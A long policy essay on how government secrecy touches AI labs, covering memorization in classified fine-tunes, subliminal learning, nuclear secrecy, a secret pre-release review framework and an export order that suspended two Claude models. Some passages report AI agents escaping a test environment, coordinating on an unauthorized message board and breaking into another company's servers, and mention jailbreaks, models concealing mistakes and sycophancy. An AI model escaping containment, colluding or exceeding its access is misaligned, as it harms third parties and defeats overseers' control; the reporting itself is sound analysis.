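It is hard to separate memorization from understanding with ordinary text, because a model that has learned arithmetic can complete a sum it never saw. Morris and colleagues avoided this problem by training small models on random strings, in which each symbol is independent of the one before. These strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can compress them only by memorizing them. The researchers enlarged the data set until the total amount memorized stopped growing, and took that plateau as the model's capacity. GPT-style models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter (a single model weight). The average was 3.51 bits with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the size of each weight added very little capacity.

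For a model with a billion parameters, this gives 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. At six bytes per word, that is enough to store the plain text of about 750 books of 100,000 words each.

The figure is an upper limit extrapolated from much smaller models. The largest model in the paper's list of capacity measurements has 6.86 million parameters, roughly 150 times fewer than a billion. B has also used its capacity for other things before the military receives it, and anything it learns in fine-tuning has to compete for space with what it already stores. A later experiment, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), found about 0.78 bits per parameter in its own family of models, which would mean just under 100 megabytes for a billion parameters. The two results don't contradict each other, because the later experiment had its models memorize random labels rather than random strings, and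 it reports the storage they achieved, not an upper limit.

Either number is far more than it takes to store a secret. Identifying one 100-by-100-meter square on the Earth's surface takes about 36 bits, so ten parameters, at 3.6 bits each, could hold the position of a missile site. But a network spreads what it learns over many weights, so no engineer could find ten parameters that hold the position and delete them.

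Whether an outsider could extract the position from the model is a separate question. Several studies, including one by Nasr and colleagues in 2023, tried to make models reproduce passages from their training data, and counted any passage they could elicit as memorized. Morris and colleagues object that the right prompt can make a language model produce almost any string, so the passage may have come from the prompt. A tester can easily control for this with B′ by giving the same prompt to B, which never saw the reports, and counting only what B′ alone gets right.

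German overstates the risk in writing that the right prompt could reveal the contents of any confidential file the model saw in training. Morris and colleagues found that as a data set grows, it becomes harder to tell whether a given text was in it, and they predict that most modern models have trained on too much data for anyone to do this reliably with an average text. But that prediction is about training on trillions of words. A model can much more easily memorize a few thousand intelligence reports, which engineers might run through it several times. A security officer also has to worry about the worst report rather than the average one, and so is right to treat all of B′ as secret, even though most of D has probably left only a faint trace in it.

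### What could travel back to the next commercial model

The original commercial model doesn't contain secrets from the classified data because it was trained before the copy was. The lab's next commercial model could pick up those secrets, because the lab will want to build it using what it learned from the military project. Those lessons could come from text the copy wrote, the copy's test results, the methods used to train the copy, or the people who worked on it.

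Text is the most serious case. Labs often train new models on the output of old ones, and B′ might write excellent analyses of logistics problems. Passages that restate secrets from D are derivatively classified and the rest are not, so someone who knows the secrets has to read each passage to tell which it is. One person could review ten pages in a morning, but reviewing the millions of examples that a training run may use is not feasible, and a program that searches for known secret terms would miss paraphrases.

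Even a perfect reader might not catch everything. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that one model can pass a trait to another through data that has no visible connection to the trait, an effect they named subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a setup in which experimenters tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982. They then fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers alone. When asked about its favorite animal, the student sometimes names the cat, and sometimes works cat puns into its answers. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model whose weights are public. Schrodi and colleagues found it in one of Google's small Gemma models, also in 2025. The effect largely disappears when the teacher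 and student start from different base models.

B′ and B₂ would share a base if the lab built B₂ by training B further. The risk would be much lower if the lab trained B₂ from scratch, because the two models would then not share a base.

In the experiments, the teacher model passed a general tendency to the student, such as a preference for cats, which is much simpler than a secret such as a ship's position. The results therefore don't show that secrets could reach a commercial product through harmless-looking numbers. The 2026 paper also attributes the effect to LoRA, which fine-tunes a model through add-on weights. If that is right, a lab that retrains all the weights of B₂ would face less risk. However, the paper's experiments concentrate on models with public weights, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the explanation may not hold for GPT-4o. For now,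 a reviewer who finds no secret in a text has not shown that a model trained on the text will learn nothing from the model that wrote it.

The law also doesn't deal well with tendencies that a model picks up in training. If training on numbers from B′ only made B₂ slightly more likely to flag fishing boats as suspicious, it is hard to see which classified fact B₂ would be restating.

Test scores can leak much less of D's contents. A score in whole percentage points can take 101 values, so it carries at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits. A thousand such scores carry at most 832 bytes, and in practice nearly all of that is about how good the model is rather than about particular reports. But if the agency's classification guide lists the score itself as secret, the lab can't use it to choose between two designs for B₂. The B₂ team could see an unclassified score even under the Pentagon's standard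 disclosure clause.

Bug reports contain more information. A useful one includes the request that caused the failure, and here the request may quote a classified report. Suppose B′ confuses east and west when a document mixes two ways of writing coordinates. The example that exposed the fault is secret, but the fault itself probably isn't, unless the guide covers weaknesses of the system. An engineer could demonstrate the fault with invented coordinates in Kansas, and the lab could then use that example to fix B₂. Someone has to write the example first, and someone with authority has to agree that it reveals nothing secret.

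Training recipes are the settings and procedures that made B′ good, such as the step size, the order of the reports, and when to stop training. A recipe the lab already had remains the lab's. If engineers developed the recipe on D at government expense, the government can argue that they produced it for the government. The technical risk depends mostly on how they describe the recipe. A step size reveals nothing about D, but an instruction to use three parts sonar recordings to one part intercepted radio traffic reveals what the military collects. The Pentagon intends to begin with unclassified data, which helps because a lab that develops its recipe on commercial satellite images can keep a complete version that used no classified data. The lab should still check whether its agreement restricts what it may publish about that stage.

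What engineers remember can also carry information from B′ to B₂. A cleared engineer has to keep classified facts to herself, but the law lets her become better at her job, and no filter can check whether she is using classified facts or general skill. If she has watched B′ fail in a particular way for six months, she will design B₂ to avoid that failure, perhaps without noticing why. The plan keeps this risk low by letting company staff see the data only rarely. But engineers who never open a report can still learn from the error curves and failed runs, and OpenAI's embedded engineers would see much of how B′ behaves. This is the hardest route back to B₂ to close, though it also carries the least data.

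### Whether one secret copy makes the original secret

Someone might argue that a lab makes its whole commercial model, B, secret by training even one copy, B′, on classified data. The argument would be that B′ is classified and differs only slightly from B (with LoRA, more than 99% of the weights may be the same), so anyone who describes how B works, or where it fails, is describing a classified system.

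Classification covers information, and the classified information in B′ is the part that came from D. The other 99% was in B before the project began, and the lab made it with its own money. B therefore doesn't become classified because it resembles B′. Similarly, the Air Force can classify the notes it writes in an atlas without classifying the atlas itself. The lab can still publish B's architecture and report B's failures in public tests.

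The argument is stronger for attacks. Because B′ inherits most of B's weights, a prompt that makes B ignore its safeguards will often work on B′ too. A paper that publishes the prompt helps the lab's customers defend themselves, but it may also help an adversary who can get text to the military model, so an official would have a real reason to want the paper delayed. If the lab found the attack on B independently, the classification order gives the official little power to require a delay. A contract could give the official that power, and a lab that values its customer might agree to a delay even if its contract doesn't require one.

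Releasing weights creates a similar problem. If B's weights are public and a spy steals B′, the spy can subtract one from the other to obtain Δ, which isolates what the military taught the model. If B's weights are private, the spy would find it harder to tell secrets from ordinary knowledge. B itself remains unclassified, but the Pentagon has a reason to prefer suppliers who keep their weights closed. A company that sells to both the military and open-source developers could come under pressure to choose between them.

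Whether the claim holds for B₂ depends on what the lab carried over from B′. If the lab trained B₂ on a million pages written by B′, it could no longer show that B₂ is free of classified information. A cautious official could then reasonably ask the lab to treat B₂ as secret until someone had examined it, and no one has a reliable way to do that. This is the only realistic way a military copy could make a commercial product secret, and the lab can avoid it by keeping text written by B′ out of B₂'s training data.

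### One-way transfer and its cost

The lab can try to keep classified information out of its commercial models by letting files move in only one direction. It sends B, and later B₂, into the classified data center, and no weights or text come back without a review. Secure networks can enforce one-way transfer with a data diode, a link with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. The published accounts of the Pentagon's plan don't describe its network connections, but a training center for classified data would almost certainly need a rule like this.

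Letting data move into the classified network but not out of it prevents most contamination. If nothing written by B′, the copy trained on classified data, can reach the lab's own servers, it doesn't matter whether subliminal learning is a general property of models or specific to LoRA. The data diode that enforces one-way transfer can't stop people from leaving with what they know, so the lab has to rely on cleared staff's legal duties to keep that knowledge from spreading.

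The weight changes produced by fine-tuning on classified data fit only the model they were made for, so engineers have to repeat the fine-tuning inside the accredited center whenever the lab releases a better model or the Pentagon changes suppliers. This makes the military version expensive to maintain. Michael told Vincent and other reporters that the Pentagon uses several models at once because the leading company changes "every month" or "maybe every week". A department that wants to switch that freely will find retrieval more convenient, because a library of documents works with any model.

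The harm to safety research is more serious. Suppose a lab trains a copy of its commercial model on intelligence reports, and the copy starts agreeing with whatever its user already believes. An analyst who suspects an attack gets a confident assessment that one is coming. The commercial model already had this habit, because it learned in training that people rate agreeable answers highly, and the classified data only made the habit easier to see. Patients and investors who use the commercial model therefore face the same problem. But the transcripts that show it are classified, and the copy has to stay in a secure facility. The lab's safety team outside the classified project may never hear of the problem, or may hear only that it should "look at agreement" from a colleague who isn't free to explain.

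An official who thought the flaw revealed a weakness in a military system would also have good grounds to classify it, because the lab found it while working for the government.

The solution is to let a few findings out of the classified project under supervision. For example, the classified team could warn in one sentence that the model becomes more agreeable after training on one-sided reports. A reviewer can check what that sentence reveals and approve it the same day, which nobody can do for a set of weights. The lab's public team could then look for the effect in B, using invented reports about, say, a company takeover, and publish the results. Before training starts, the lab and the Pentagon would have to agree on this process, including a named reviewer, a list of failures that are presumed safe to report, and a deadline to keep an unsure reviewer from simply waiting.

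A lab can also do part of the work before the copy leaves. If it fine-tunes B on one-sided public documents and tests the result on its own servers at its own expense, it owns the findings and doesn't need permission to fix or describe the flaws it finds. Some flaws would still appear only with the classified data.

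## Safety tests whose results or criteria are secret

A lab can also run into government secrecy when it tests a model for danger, even if it has never had a defense contract. Anthropic's tests for nuclear risk fall under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The reviews of unreleased models that the White House set up in 2026 rest on an executive order and on terms that labs accept voluntarily. Both arrangements can limit what a lab's researchers know about their own model or can say about it.

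### Nuclear secrets that a lab could create by accident

Restricted Data, the act's term for nuclear secrets, covers data on designing, making and using nuclear weapons, on producing plutonium and enriched uranium, and on using those materials to generate energy, except what the government has declassified. Even private fusion research has come under the act. Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret". As Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?*, it is classified as soon as someone produces it, even a student working alone. No official has to classify it, and the ownership test that protects a lab's other experiments doesn't apply.

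A 1979 case, *United States v. Progressive*, shows how broadly the rule can apply. The magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland, who had interviewed scientists and government employees and worked out how a hydrogen bomb is built. The government argued that even if the separate facts were public, the danger lay in "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". A federal judge, with some apprehension, blocked publication. The government dropped the case later that year after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court reviewed the decision.

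A lab could unintentionally end up in Morland's position. Suppose a tester asks a model questions about weapons physics, and the model combines facts from open textbooks into a correct answer that the government has never released. Under the act, the transcript is Restricted Data as soon as the model produces it, even though the lab paid for the test and nobody involved has a clearance. Zhang and Henderson think a court would very likely find that such an output communicates Restricted Data, even if every fact the model combined was public.

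A tester who asked a model how a weapon works would probably not know whether its answer was correct. Only people who know how real weapons work can judge that, and their clearances forbid them to tell her. Even marking an answer correct could reveal a secret, because it would confirm which of the model's guesses was right. A lab working alone can measure how readily a model talks about bombs, but it can't reliably measure whether the model's answers are accurate.

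Producing the transcript is not itself a crime. The act punishes people who communicate or receive Restricted Data intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so. It also lets the attorney general ask a court to stop anyone about to break the law. A tester who emails a transcript to a colleague or puts it in a shared database has communicated it, and even if she intends no harm, she could meet the lower standard of "reason to believe." Zhang and Henderson note that the judge in the *Progressive* case considered that standard met once the government had shown that the article could do harm. They suggest that a court could also count a developer's own warnings against it, and they cite Anthropic's statement of October 2024 that models were getting substantially closer to posing real cyber and nuclear risks. If they are right, the more openly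 a lab warns about nuclear risk, the more evidence prosecutors would have against it. Their argument relies on an analogy with one ruling that binds no other court, so a lab's lawyer should treat it as a risk, not settled law.

The act could also apply to model weights. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if anyone can download a model and retrieve nuclear secrets from it, its weights, or at least the ones that encode the secrets, may be born secret. If the developer keeps the weights private and can filter the model's outputs, perhaps only the outputs are born secret. Nobody has tested this in court, but it gives developers a legal reason, as well as a safety reason, to filter nuclear information.

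### Anthropic's work with the nuclear weapons agency

The people who can grade a model's answers work for or with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the US nuclear arsenal. Its experts have tested Anthropic's Claude models in a secure setting. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had built a classifier with the NNSA to flag conversations about developing nuclear weapons.

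Anthropic built the classifier without receiving the secrets behind it. NNSA gave the company a list of indicators that distinguish talk of weapons development from ordinary talk of nuclear power, medicine or policy, and wrote the list so that Anthropic's engineers could use it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, ran it on conversations invented for the test, and refined it with NNSA's help. Anthropic reported that in preliminary tests the classifier caught about 95% of the weapons queries and raised no false alarms.

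Those figures are hard to interpret without the test set. Let d be the share of dangerous conversations that the classifier catches, f the share of harmless ones it flags by mistake, and p the share of all conversations that are dangerous. The chance that a flagged conversation really is dangerous is

P = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

If one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 95% of the dangerous ones but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, more than 99 of every 100 flags are mistakes. A small test can't rule that out, because even a classifier that raises no false alarms on 100 harmless prompts could have a true false-alarm rate as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). People who use Claude also write stranger things than people who write test prompts. The classifier may well work better than this, but only figures from real traffic can show that.

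Anthropic published an outline of the method and the headline results, and offered to share its approach with other developers, but it did not publish the indicators. It has said even less about NNSA's tests of the models themselves. The May 2025 system card for its Claude 4 models (the safety report that accompanied their release) said that Anthropic does not publish the results of these tests and that NNSA gives the company only high-level metrics and guidance. The secrecy therefore also applies inside the lab, where researchers may not learn why NNSA found one version of Claude more concerning than the last.

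The government has a strong case for keeping the details of these tests secret. A weapons program could use the correct answers, and someone trying to evade the classifier could use the indicators. But without helping anyone build a bomb, Anthropic could report how many harmless prompts the test contained, how often the classifier is wrong in live use, and whether NNSA's findings ever delayed a release.

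The partnership also depends on a relationship with the government that most developers don't have. Zhang and Henderson write that "backchannel conversations" might work for a handful of big labs, but that smaller labs will reach the same capabilities and need a clear process. They want the government to set thresholds for when a model raises questions of nuclear secrecy and to tell developers how to test for them. In 2026 the White House set up a process for testing frontier models, mainly for cyber capabilities, but declined to publish it.

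### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. It concerns "covered frontier models" but doesn't define the term. According to the *Complaint* (2026) that the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed when it sued for the rules, the order gave agencies 60 days to create two things. One was "a classified benchmarking process" to set the threshold at which a model counts as covered, and the other was a voluntary framework under which developers would work with the government. The order does not call for the framework to be classified.

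Under this system, a lab that is about to finish a powerful model would ask the government whether the model is covered. The director of the National Security Agency makes that decision, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). If the model is covered, the lab would give the government up to 30 days of access before anyone else outside the company. Selected "trusted partners" would then get the model before its public release.

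A lab may formally decline to take part. But ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a different power, export control, to cut off foreign nationals' access to two Claude models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), observed that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded". A lab's managers could reasonably conclude that a government with that power will remember who refused a 30-day preview. A lab that took part for that reason would be doing more than the order legally requires.

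The White House finished its AI framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported on August 3 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and that an official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies. A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would see the details. Outsiders know about the framework's contents mostly from people who attended White House meetings that week.

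The people who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* said the framework defines a covered model as a closed one (its weights are not public) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. They said it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". So even a company that has read the framework may not know whether its next model is covered. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release instead of early versions.

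### Thirty days with limited access to the model

Axios reported that during the government's review, "employees would be limited from accessing models", which would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Nolan took this to mean that a company's staff would have restricted use of their own model. The wording does not make clear whether the limit would apply to every copy or only to the one under review, or whether the company might exempt a few safety researchers.

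There is a good safety reason to limit who can run a new model. Labs often use a model internally for weeks before releasing it, and outside rules rarely cover that period. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models, including an unreleased one, escaped an internal test and broke into another company's servers. Letting fewer people run a new model and logging each use leaves fewer chances for a similar incident to happen unnoticed.

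How much the limit hinders research depends on how broadly a lab applies it. Suppose a company releases a covered model every two months and each one spends 30 days in review. If the limit covers every copy, the company's researchers will have restricted access to the newest model about half the time. The last month before a release is also when safety staff look into odd behavior found late in testing. A researcher who notices in the final week that a model conceals its mistakes would want to run thousands more trials, and the limit could push that work past the release date or onto an older model. If the limit covers only the copy the government holds, it would barely affect her work.

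Limits on what staff may say after a test could matter more than limits on who can run the model. Axios reported on August 3 that the framework was supposed to spell out confidentiality, insider-risk and nondisclosure requirements. Some of these terms presumably protect the lab, which wants officials to keep quiet about any unreleased model it hands over. Others might bind the lab. If government testers find that a model is unusually good at breaking into power grids, the lab would want to fix the model, warn its customers and put the finding in its system card. Whether it may do all of that depends on terms the public hasn't seen and on whether the finding is classified.

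### What there is reason to hide

People who argue about the framework's secrecy are often arguing about different kinds of information, and a good reason for hiding one kind may not justify hiding another. The first kind is dangerous details that a test can reveal, such as a working attack on a hospital's software. The second is the government's test methods and thresholds, meaning the questions it asks and the score at which a model becomes covered. The third is the rules of process, which set who takes part, how long a review lasts, what a lab must agree to and how it can object.

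Almost nobody wants the government to publish dangerous details, but it is harder to decide how long to withhold them and from whom, since the owner of the vulnerable software needs to know first. The order created a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, where companies and agencies share and prioritize software vulnerabilities. A columnist at Semafor argued that the main use of the reviews is to give Washington a head start on what is coming, which could be valuable for attack as well as defense. An agency that wants to use a weakness against a foreign government has a reason not to tell the lab that could fix it. The lab's ordinary customers would then be exposed, with no way to find out.

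The arguments for and against secrecy are more evenly balanced for test methods and thresholds. If the government published its test questions, they would soon turn up in training data, and later models could score well from memory. If a lab knew that a model counted as covered at a score of 70, it could train one to score 69. An adversary could also learn from a published threshold which capabilities the United States finds alarming. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, acknowledged in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark.

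The threshold will be hard to hide completely, however. Each time outsiders learn whether a model is covered, they can narrow down where the threshold is. If a model that scores 60 on a similar public test is not covered and one that scores 70 is, the threshold corresponds to a score between 60 and 70 on that test. The labs will learn this first because they submit the models. They also have the strongest motive to stay just under the threshold, and they will have the best estimate of it, while independent researchers will have the worst.

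Mistakes in secret tests are also less likely to get fixed. Anyone who runs a public test can find a badly worded question or a wrong answer key, but only people with clearance can find the faults in a classified one, and they may be the people who wrote it. RUSI compares the order with the European Union's AI Act, which gives the EU's AI Office published legal powers to demand information from developers, evaluate their models and bring in independent experts. RUSI objects less to government access than to a classified threshold that "no one outside can see". A reasonable compromise would keep the live questions secret, release retired ones, and let a few cleared outsiders check whether the scores predict anything.

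The Semafor columnist wrote that keeping the whole process secret inspires no confidence, and that nobody approves drugs or crash-tests cars by secret methods. But he thinks the government has no good test to hide, because the science of testing these models is too young ("there isn't a ball to hide yet"). If he is right, publishing the tests would do little harm and would let outsiders help improve them.

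The public can't rely on the government's civilian testers, either. The Commerce Department's AI testing center, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In August, members of Congress asked why it had stopped publishing reports on how safely certain systems performed. Former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The center has no permanent leader and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, so it may have stopped publishing as much for lack of staff as because of policy.

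The case for hiding procedural rules is the weakest. Chilson said there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". The Daily Signal reported that defenders of the secrecy had cited national security and the evolving nature of the document. But publishing a rule that reviews last 30 days, or that a lab may appeal to a named official, would not help an adversary attack anything. The framework was changing, as the outlet also reported that the administration was considering adding open models, which the August version left out. But agencies often publish rules and amend them later.

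Both opponents and supporters of AI regulation have objected to the secret rules. Nolan quoted Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes AI regulation, calling the framework a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger regulation, made a similar complaint in Rocco's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, and said elsewhere that a rulebook only tech companies can read doesn't work. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who wants a civilian agency to do the job, called it disappointing that the White House had blocked publication. Smaller labs don't know whether they could submit a model, and they worry that customers may come to prefer products that look government-approved.

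It is harder to decide whether the names of the trusted partners should be secret. A list of the companies with early access to a powerful model would be useful to spies and would reveal some of a lab's customers. But early access is also worth money, and an official could grant it as a favor. The government could keep the names secret and still publish the criteria, the number of partners and the procedure for companies it rejects.

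### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act and sued them on September 1. The defendants are the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's export control bureau. In its complaint, the group asked only for what it called the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture": the framework's text, the participants, the terms and the criteria for access. The group did not ask for classified benchmarks or thresholds, a distinction much like Chilson's. It also asked for the records quickly, because labs release new models every few weeks or months and a rulebook that arrives after several releases can no longer affect them.

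The complaint argues that the secrecy hurts safety work because independent evaluators studying a newly discovered failure can't know whether the government's review tests for it, or whether the fixes they publish duplicate or conflict with what federal officials privately require. This is a plaintiff's argument, and the complaint names no study that went wrong for this reason. It is still plausible, because two groups that can't see each other's tests will sometimes do the same work twice and miss the same problems.

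The group narrowed its request in mid-September. On October 30, ONCD replied for all four agencies that they were withholding all 30 records they had found, totaling 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that ONCD did this despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. The most detailed account is *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, a small news site that worked from the letter and its Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and gives the legal ground for withholding it.

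| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31, 2026 | 7 | National security; a cybersecurity statute; privilege |
| Draft executive order on AI security, May 24, 2026 | 7 | Privilege |
| 28 emails and letters to AI labs naming trusted partners, June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 46 | National security; a cybersecurity statute; confidential business information |

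The national security ground, Exemption 1, is surprising because it covers only records that officials have properly classified. On August 3 a White House official had discussed the framework as unclassified, telling reporters that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The official may have been careless, the seven pages may include a classified passage, such as one about the threshold, or someone may have classified the document later. The 2009 executive order on classification allows officials to classify a record after a request for it has arrived, but only document by document and with the involvement of the agency's head, deputy head or a designated senior official. A judge could ask the agencies which of these happened.

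If only part of a document is classified, the agencies must release whatever they can reasonably separate from that part. They say there is nothing to separate, which is hard to believe of a document that was supposed to set out procedures, intellectual property protections and nondisclosure terms, and that officials went over in a meeting with many companies.

The claim of privilege is also weaker for the framework itself, because the privilege protects the advice and drafts that lead to a decision much better than it protects the decision, and the White House had announced that the framework was complete. The privilege applies more readily to the draft executive order. The agencies identified that draft as the record covering the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE, and said it includes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. So the public still has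 no official statement of which law, if any, authorizes the reviews.

The index accompanying the refusal shows that officials were naming trusted partners to labs by June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework, and that they took the names from customer lists submitted to ONCD in confidence. This suggests the labs had a large part in deciding who would get early access, at least by supplying the names that officials chose from.

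Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds as of November 6.

### The public reports on the Hugging Face incident

Labs and outside evaluators were much more open about a serious safety failure that summer. In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI test got out of their test environment and gained unauthorized access to servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About six weeks later, on August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. According to the complaint, the report reconstructed the incident, explained why the safeguards had failed and set out planned changes, such as tighter limits on internet access and better monitoring.

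OpenAI had also invited two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, and they published their own analysis the same day. They analyzed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity and found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

Because both reports were public, readers could compare the company's explanation with one from people who don't work for it, and consider whether each planned safeguard would have stopped something that actually happened. Other labs could look for the same weakness in their own test environments. Readers could also compare incidents across labs, because several labs disclosed breaches that summer. For example, one of Meta's models broke into another company's systems during a test after a misconfiguration by the contractor Irregular let it onto the internet.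 Nolan reported that Irregular attributed the incident to the same type of error that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Outsiders could not have made that connection if Anthropic had kept its incident private.

This openness had limits. OpenAI chose the investigators, who worked from transcripts of its own agents, and a reader with only the reports can't check the count of 700. OpenAI also had little chance of keeping the matter quiet, since the victim was another company. But the reports show that a lab can explain within weeks how a test failed, in enough detail for others to learn from it.

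It is unclear whether a lab could do the same if a model escaped during a government review under the June 2026 order. If the model was working on the classified benchmark, the lab could not release the transcripts or show them to an uncleared evaluator, because they would contain the benchmark's questions. If the test was unclassified, what the lab could publish would depend on the framework's nondisclosure terms, which are in the seven pages the government is withholding.

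## An export order that shut two Claude models for everyone

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department issued an export-control order requiring Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off that night for every customer worldwide, including Americans. The order shows how a rule about one group can restrict everyone when a company can't tell who belongs to that group. A lab that has to keep defense secrets from some of its staff can run into the same problem, although this order did not come from a contract, no official had classified the models, and nobody was stopped from publishing a paper.

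### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, has strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic understood that the government was concerned users could get around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks.

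Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave the order in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Bloomberg saw a copy, and News Times carried its report, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick required a license before Anthropic provided either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". He included deemed exports, so the rule also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. Until Anthropic had a license, the order effectively banned it from providing the models to anyone the rule covered.

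The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. A person close to Anthropic told the Financial Times that the company had 90 minutes to comply, in an article republished by The Irish Times as *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Anthropic suspended both models for all users because it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed available.

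Until then, Anthropic had little reason to build such a check. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had advised that using software remotely, without receiving its code, is not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. The law firm called it unprecedented to base a worldwide license requirement for every foreign person on rules about military intelligence in specific countries, such as China and Russia.

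Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada and a customer of Anthropic, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. It argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export-control statute. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

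By then the government had withdrawn the order in two steps. In a letter of June 26, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick dropped the license requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, "including deemed export or deemed reexport", as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. Fable 5 returned for everyone the next day. Mythos 5 remained available only to a limited set of American organizations while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government.

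### What happened to Anthropic's own researchers

On the day of the order, Anthropic confirmed in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order covered its foreign employees. Gold wrote in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (2026) that many of them would be unable to access the two models. But a spokesperson declined to comment when Reuters asked whether foreign-born staff would lose access, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026).

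The June 26 letter is the best evidence that the license requirement applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. In it, Lutnick exempted them from the requirement for Mythos 5, which he would not have needed to do unless it had applied to them for the previous two weeks. No public report describes a license that Anthropic obtained for them in that time, so they probably lost access, but neither the company nor the press has confirmed it. For the last four days of the order, a foreign researcher at Anthropic could legally use Mythos 5 but still needed a license for Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards.

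Anthropic's American staff may have kept using the models. A company can sort employees by immigration status far more easily than customers, because it can ask employees for their status and restrict individual accounts. In its statements, Anthropic describes cutting off "customers" and "users" but doesn't explain what it did internally.

Some safety work continued during the suspension. Anthropic trained a new classifier to address the government's concern, and researchers from the Commerce Department's AI testing center tested it. It is not known whether foreign nationals took part, or what happened to safety research unrelated to the dispute, such as studies of why Mythos 5 behaves as it does.

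Accounts of confusion among the staff don't establish who had lost access. NDTV, relaying the New York Times, quoted employees who asked each other what to tell clients and whether anyone knew what to believe, but they were asking about the government's reasons. Rumors also spread that one famous researcher could no longer use his own work. IBTimes UK repeated them in its headline, *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out*, then reported that the order didn't apply to him because he had a green card. This is a weak source, but it is right that the order didn't apply to permanent residents.

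The effect on outside researchers is clearer. Anyone studying Fable 5 through an ordinary account lost access, including American safety researchers. The UK government's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, and under the order its non-American staff would have needed a license to test them again. Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the Financial Times that export control was "very poorly suited" to the government's aim because it shut out allies who were meant to use the models for cyber defense.

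### How many researchers such an order could reach

There is no public count of the foreign nationals who work at Anthropic or other frontier labs. The nearest substitute is the think tank MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024), which covers researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of those working at American institutions, 37% had earned their first degree in the United States and 38% in China, so nearly two-thirds had probably grown up outside the United States. An export order would cover a smaller share, because many of these people have since become permanent residents or citizens.

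Albergotti (2026) argued in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that if the government applied the same rule to other labs, developing frontier models at all might become illegal, because so many foreigners work on them. That is an overstatement, since the department can grant licenses. But a lab would find it hard to work normally if many of its researchers couldn't open the newest model until a license arrived.

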